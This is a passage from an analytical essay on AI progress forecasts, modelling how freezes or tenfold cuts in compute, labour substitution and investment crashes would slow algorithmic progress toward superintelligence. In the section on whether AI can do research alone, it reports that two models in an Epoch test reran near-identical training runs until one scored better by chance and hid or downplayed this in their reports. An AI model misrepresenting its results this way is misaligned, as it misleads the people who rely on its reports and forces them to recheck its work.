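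growth rate of A after t years = g ÷ (1 + b × g × t)

Here g is the initial growth rate. If algorithms were improving threefold a year, g is about 1.1. With b at 1, an illustrative value, algorithms would become 6.5 times better over five years, compared with 243 times at the old rate, and training compute would add no further gain.

This calculation leaves out the extra labour that AI itself could supply. The AI Futures Model, a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, includes it. With settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its makers, the simulation projected that AI would take over programming at a developer in 2030 and reach superintelligence 1.3 years later. The group revised its forecasts in November 2026, after this projection.

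| Compute stops growing | AI takes over programming | From then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

An early freeze thus delays automated programming by nine years, while a late freeze delays it by only one year. A developer keeps its existing chips when growth stops, so it loses almost nothing in the first months. The loss grows with the compute it would otherwise have added. By 2029 the developer in this simulation already has most of the compute it needs for automated programming, though a freeze still triples the time from automated programming to superintelligence.

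### When compute falls tenfold

In a later version of the simulation, a developer's research compute falls tenfold and then stays constant. Progress is about six times slower in the median case than if compute had frozen without the cut, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The delay relative to continued growth would be even longer.

Older forecasting models handle such a cut badly because they calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by the quality of today's algorithms. If the cut reduced that total, the developer's best AI would suddenly get worse, although nobody had deleted it. If the cut left the total intact, every new algorithm would improve training runs that had finished years earlier, so the cut would appear to do little harm. The modified simulation avoids both errors by applying each algorithm only to compute used after its discovery:

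growth rate of K = T × A ÷ K

K is the effective compute that has gone into the best AI so far, and T is the training compute used per year. The tenfold cut divides T by 10 and research effort by 10^z. Compare the two developers at moments when they have the same K, and let N be the number of times slower the one with less compute progresses:

1. It has a tenth of the training compute but progresses only N times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10/N times better. It took longer to get there and had more time to improve them.
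2. Better algorithms are harder to improve further, by a factor of (10/N)^b. Research effort is also 10^z times smaller, so its algorithms improve 10^z × (10/N)^b times more slowly.
3. With constant hardware, capability and algorithms slow down by the same factor. Therefore N = 10^z × (10/N)^b, which gives:

N = 10^((z + b)/(1 + b))

Solving the equations directly confirms this. With constant research effort R, the algorithms eventually improve in proportion to (R × t)^(1/b), and K rises in proportion to T × R^(1/b) × t^(1 + 1/b). Dividing T by 10 and R by 10^z multiplies the time needed to reach any given K by the same N.

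The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If ideas never get harder to find (b = 0), progress slows only as much as research effort does. If they get harder extremely fast, better algorithms can't make up for any of the lost compute, and progress becomes ten times slower.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.2 | 2.9 times slower | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| z = 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
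| z = 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| z = 0.8 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The group had estimated from interviews and surveys that ten times the experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times more effective, which corresponds to z = 0.4. A sixfold slowdown then requires b to be about 1.7. But z should rise once AI does most of the research, because ideas become plentiful while the compute to test them stays scarce. At z = 0.6, b needs to be only 0.8. If the cut comes two years before AI takes over programming, when z is lower, the median slowdown in the simulation is closer to fivefold.

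A simpler calculation for a laboratory staffed by AI gives a similar result. A cut in compute reduces both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run. Suppose that research output rises with the square root of compute and of labour, and that multiplying the number of parallel workers by some factor helps only as much as making each one faster by the square root of that factor. A fivefold cut then makes progress 5^0.75, or 3.3, times slower. The formula for N gives 3.5 for the same cut if it gives six for a tenfold cut.

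A sixfold slowdown would turn a one-year wait into six years and a ten-year wait into 60. The simulation may also underestimate the slowdown for the developer with less compute, because it treats all training as one continuous run. In practice, some improvements require training a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

Some people want to cause such a slowdown deliberately. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, let auditors check the figures, and move most of their compute from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the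 limit would cut its compute for capabilities research more than fourfold, which by the formula would make progress about three times slower. A delay of only a year is therefore plausible if they expect the explosion to be about six months away.

### Can labour replace compute?

All the forecasts above assume that research depends on compute at least as much as on people. If researchers could make the same progress with far fewer experiments, a spending cut would cause less delay, and AI that did research could speed up progress without more chips.

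Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone achieves nothing. At σ = 1, more of either input always helps, but with diminishing returns. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The table assumes both inputs have equal weight at the start.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour | A tenth of the compute |
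|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | no gain | no gain | 10 times slower |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times faster | 5.7 times faster | 4.1 times slower |
| 1 | 3.2 times faster | no limit | 3.2 times slower |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times faster | no limit | 2.2 times slower |

These figures are for research effort alone. A developer with less compute would also have less for training.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even unlimited labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. But manufacturing is a doubtful guide, because a factory can't produce goods without machines and materials, while a researcher can sometimes replace an experiment with a better argument or a smaller test.

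In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted total research compute, they got about 2.6. They got about zero when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so that the number of experiments a developer can run near that size is what matters. The same data therefore supports almost every position in the debate, depending on whether small experiments are informative. The transformer's history gives mixed evidence on that.

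If an unlimited number of far more brilliant researchers could barely speed up progress, today's workforce would already be close to the point where more talent is useless, and fewer, weaker researchers would have done almost as well. Developers evidently don't believe this, since they pay enormous sums for the best people. This argument works best against the claim that labour hardly matters at all. It is weaker against an estimate like σ = 0.7, at which losing nine-tenths of the workforce would still make research four times slower.

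### Acceleration without more chips

If labour can replace enough compute, AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms would let the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on two exponents. Let y measure how much research effort rises with labour, and suppose that the AI workforce grows in proportion to A. Then:

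growth rate of A = constant × A^(y − b)

If y is larger than b, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates even with no new chips. This is sometimes called a software-only singularity. If y is smaller than b, progress slows, though more gently than it would with human researchers alone. The estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues used implies that y is about 0.64 times b, which is too low for acceleration. But a modest gain in an AI's ability may increase its usefulness as a researcher by far more, which would raise the effective y.

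The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

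Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors and now works at METR, took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to produce this result. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times faster to double the overall pace. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up ideas sooner, she settled on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated a gain of about 12-fold, but people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

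Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. After allowing for the growth in research compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, which fits his account, although the figures don't show how much went to research. METR saw evidence that he couldn't, so outsiders have no good way to choose between the two estimates.

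If Tadepalli is right, a fall in spending would remove much of the recent acceleration. If METR is right, less of that acceleration depends on buying more chips, but the AI researchers themselves run on chips, so a cut would still mean fewer of them and fewer experiments.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, whose earlier model linked AI research to Cotra's forecast, considers what the assessment means for a software-only acceleration. He argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, which rules out a σ near zero but not a compute bottleneck a little later. He had always considered the later bottleneck more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips might never find them. He considers the evidence moderate and thinks it "could go either way".

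The assessment also raises doubts about the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, their simulation had put the chance of this below 4%, even at its most aggressive settings. The estimate that a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower comes from the same simulation, so its interval of 3.5 to 8 is probably too narrow. The estimate could be too high or too low, because more capable AI researchers would make some experiments unnecessary but also make better use of each additional chip.

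### Can AI do the research alone?

A software-only acceleration needs AI that can carry out research with little human help. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI can do this by asking two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

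Neither came close to the human method's gain. Sol's best method achieved 35% of it by a generous measure, but also made training slower. With equal training time and excluding gains from rerunning experiments, it achieved 15%. It also seems to draw on methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which would use up much of the time automation saves.

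Lack of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the test, had probably seen the human method in training, but neither matched it. Astra reimplemented part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up.

This is good evidence that public models of mid-2026 could not yet replace researchers, but it covers only one discovery. It is also compatible with what METR found at Anthropic, where people use stronger, unreleased models and still choose and check much of the work. AI can make researchers much faster without being able to work alone. Fully automated research could still arrive soon, since Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on the test than recent ones.

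### If investors stopped paying

A crash in AI investment would hurt some developers much more than others. OpenAI's losses are about as large as its revenue, so without outside money it would have to cut its costs by about half once its reserves ran out. It would probably protect the computing that serves paying customers, which would mean cutting research by more than half. Anthropic has a much smaller operating loss and has just sold shares on a record scale. It could keep research at its current level for years if customers kept paying and it could get out of some of its future commitments. A crash that began with disappointing sales would hurt both companies.

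Compute would fall less than spending, because installed chips would remain and their owners would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. If rents halved, a developer with half the budget could use as many chips as before. The industry's first years of a crash would resemble a freeze more than a tenfold cut. But chips eventually wear out, and suppliers who had cancelled new factories would need years to recover.

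People disagree about what a crash would do to research on new ideas. Some think abundant money helps every approach, because investors will fund anyone with a promising idea and large developers can afford basic research on the side. Others reply that the money has mostly gone into products built on language models. François Chollet has complained that these models "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that progress was faster when far fewer people explored more directions. Richard Sutton has also said that basic research is hard to fund.

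The boom did fund some alternatives, including Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. A crash would make chips cheaper for such groups, and more researchers might be willing to join them. But they have little revenue and would lose their investors too, so those that already had several years of money in the bank would gain the most. If AGI requires an idea that language models lack, a crash might delay it less than compute-based forecasts imply, but there is little evidence that a crash would bring AGI forward.

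The timing of a crash could matter as much as its depth. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a developer's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, a crash in 2028 would come too late to delay that step but could still slow later progress. If AGI is ten or more years away, reaching it requires investors to fund several more generations of chips, and a freeze in 2028 would affect nearly all of the remaining work.
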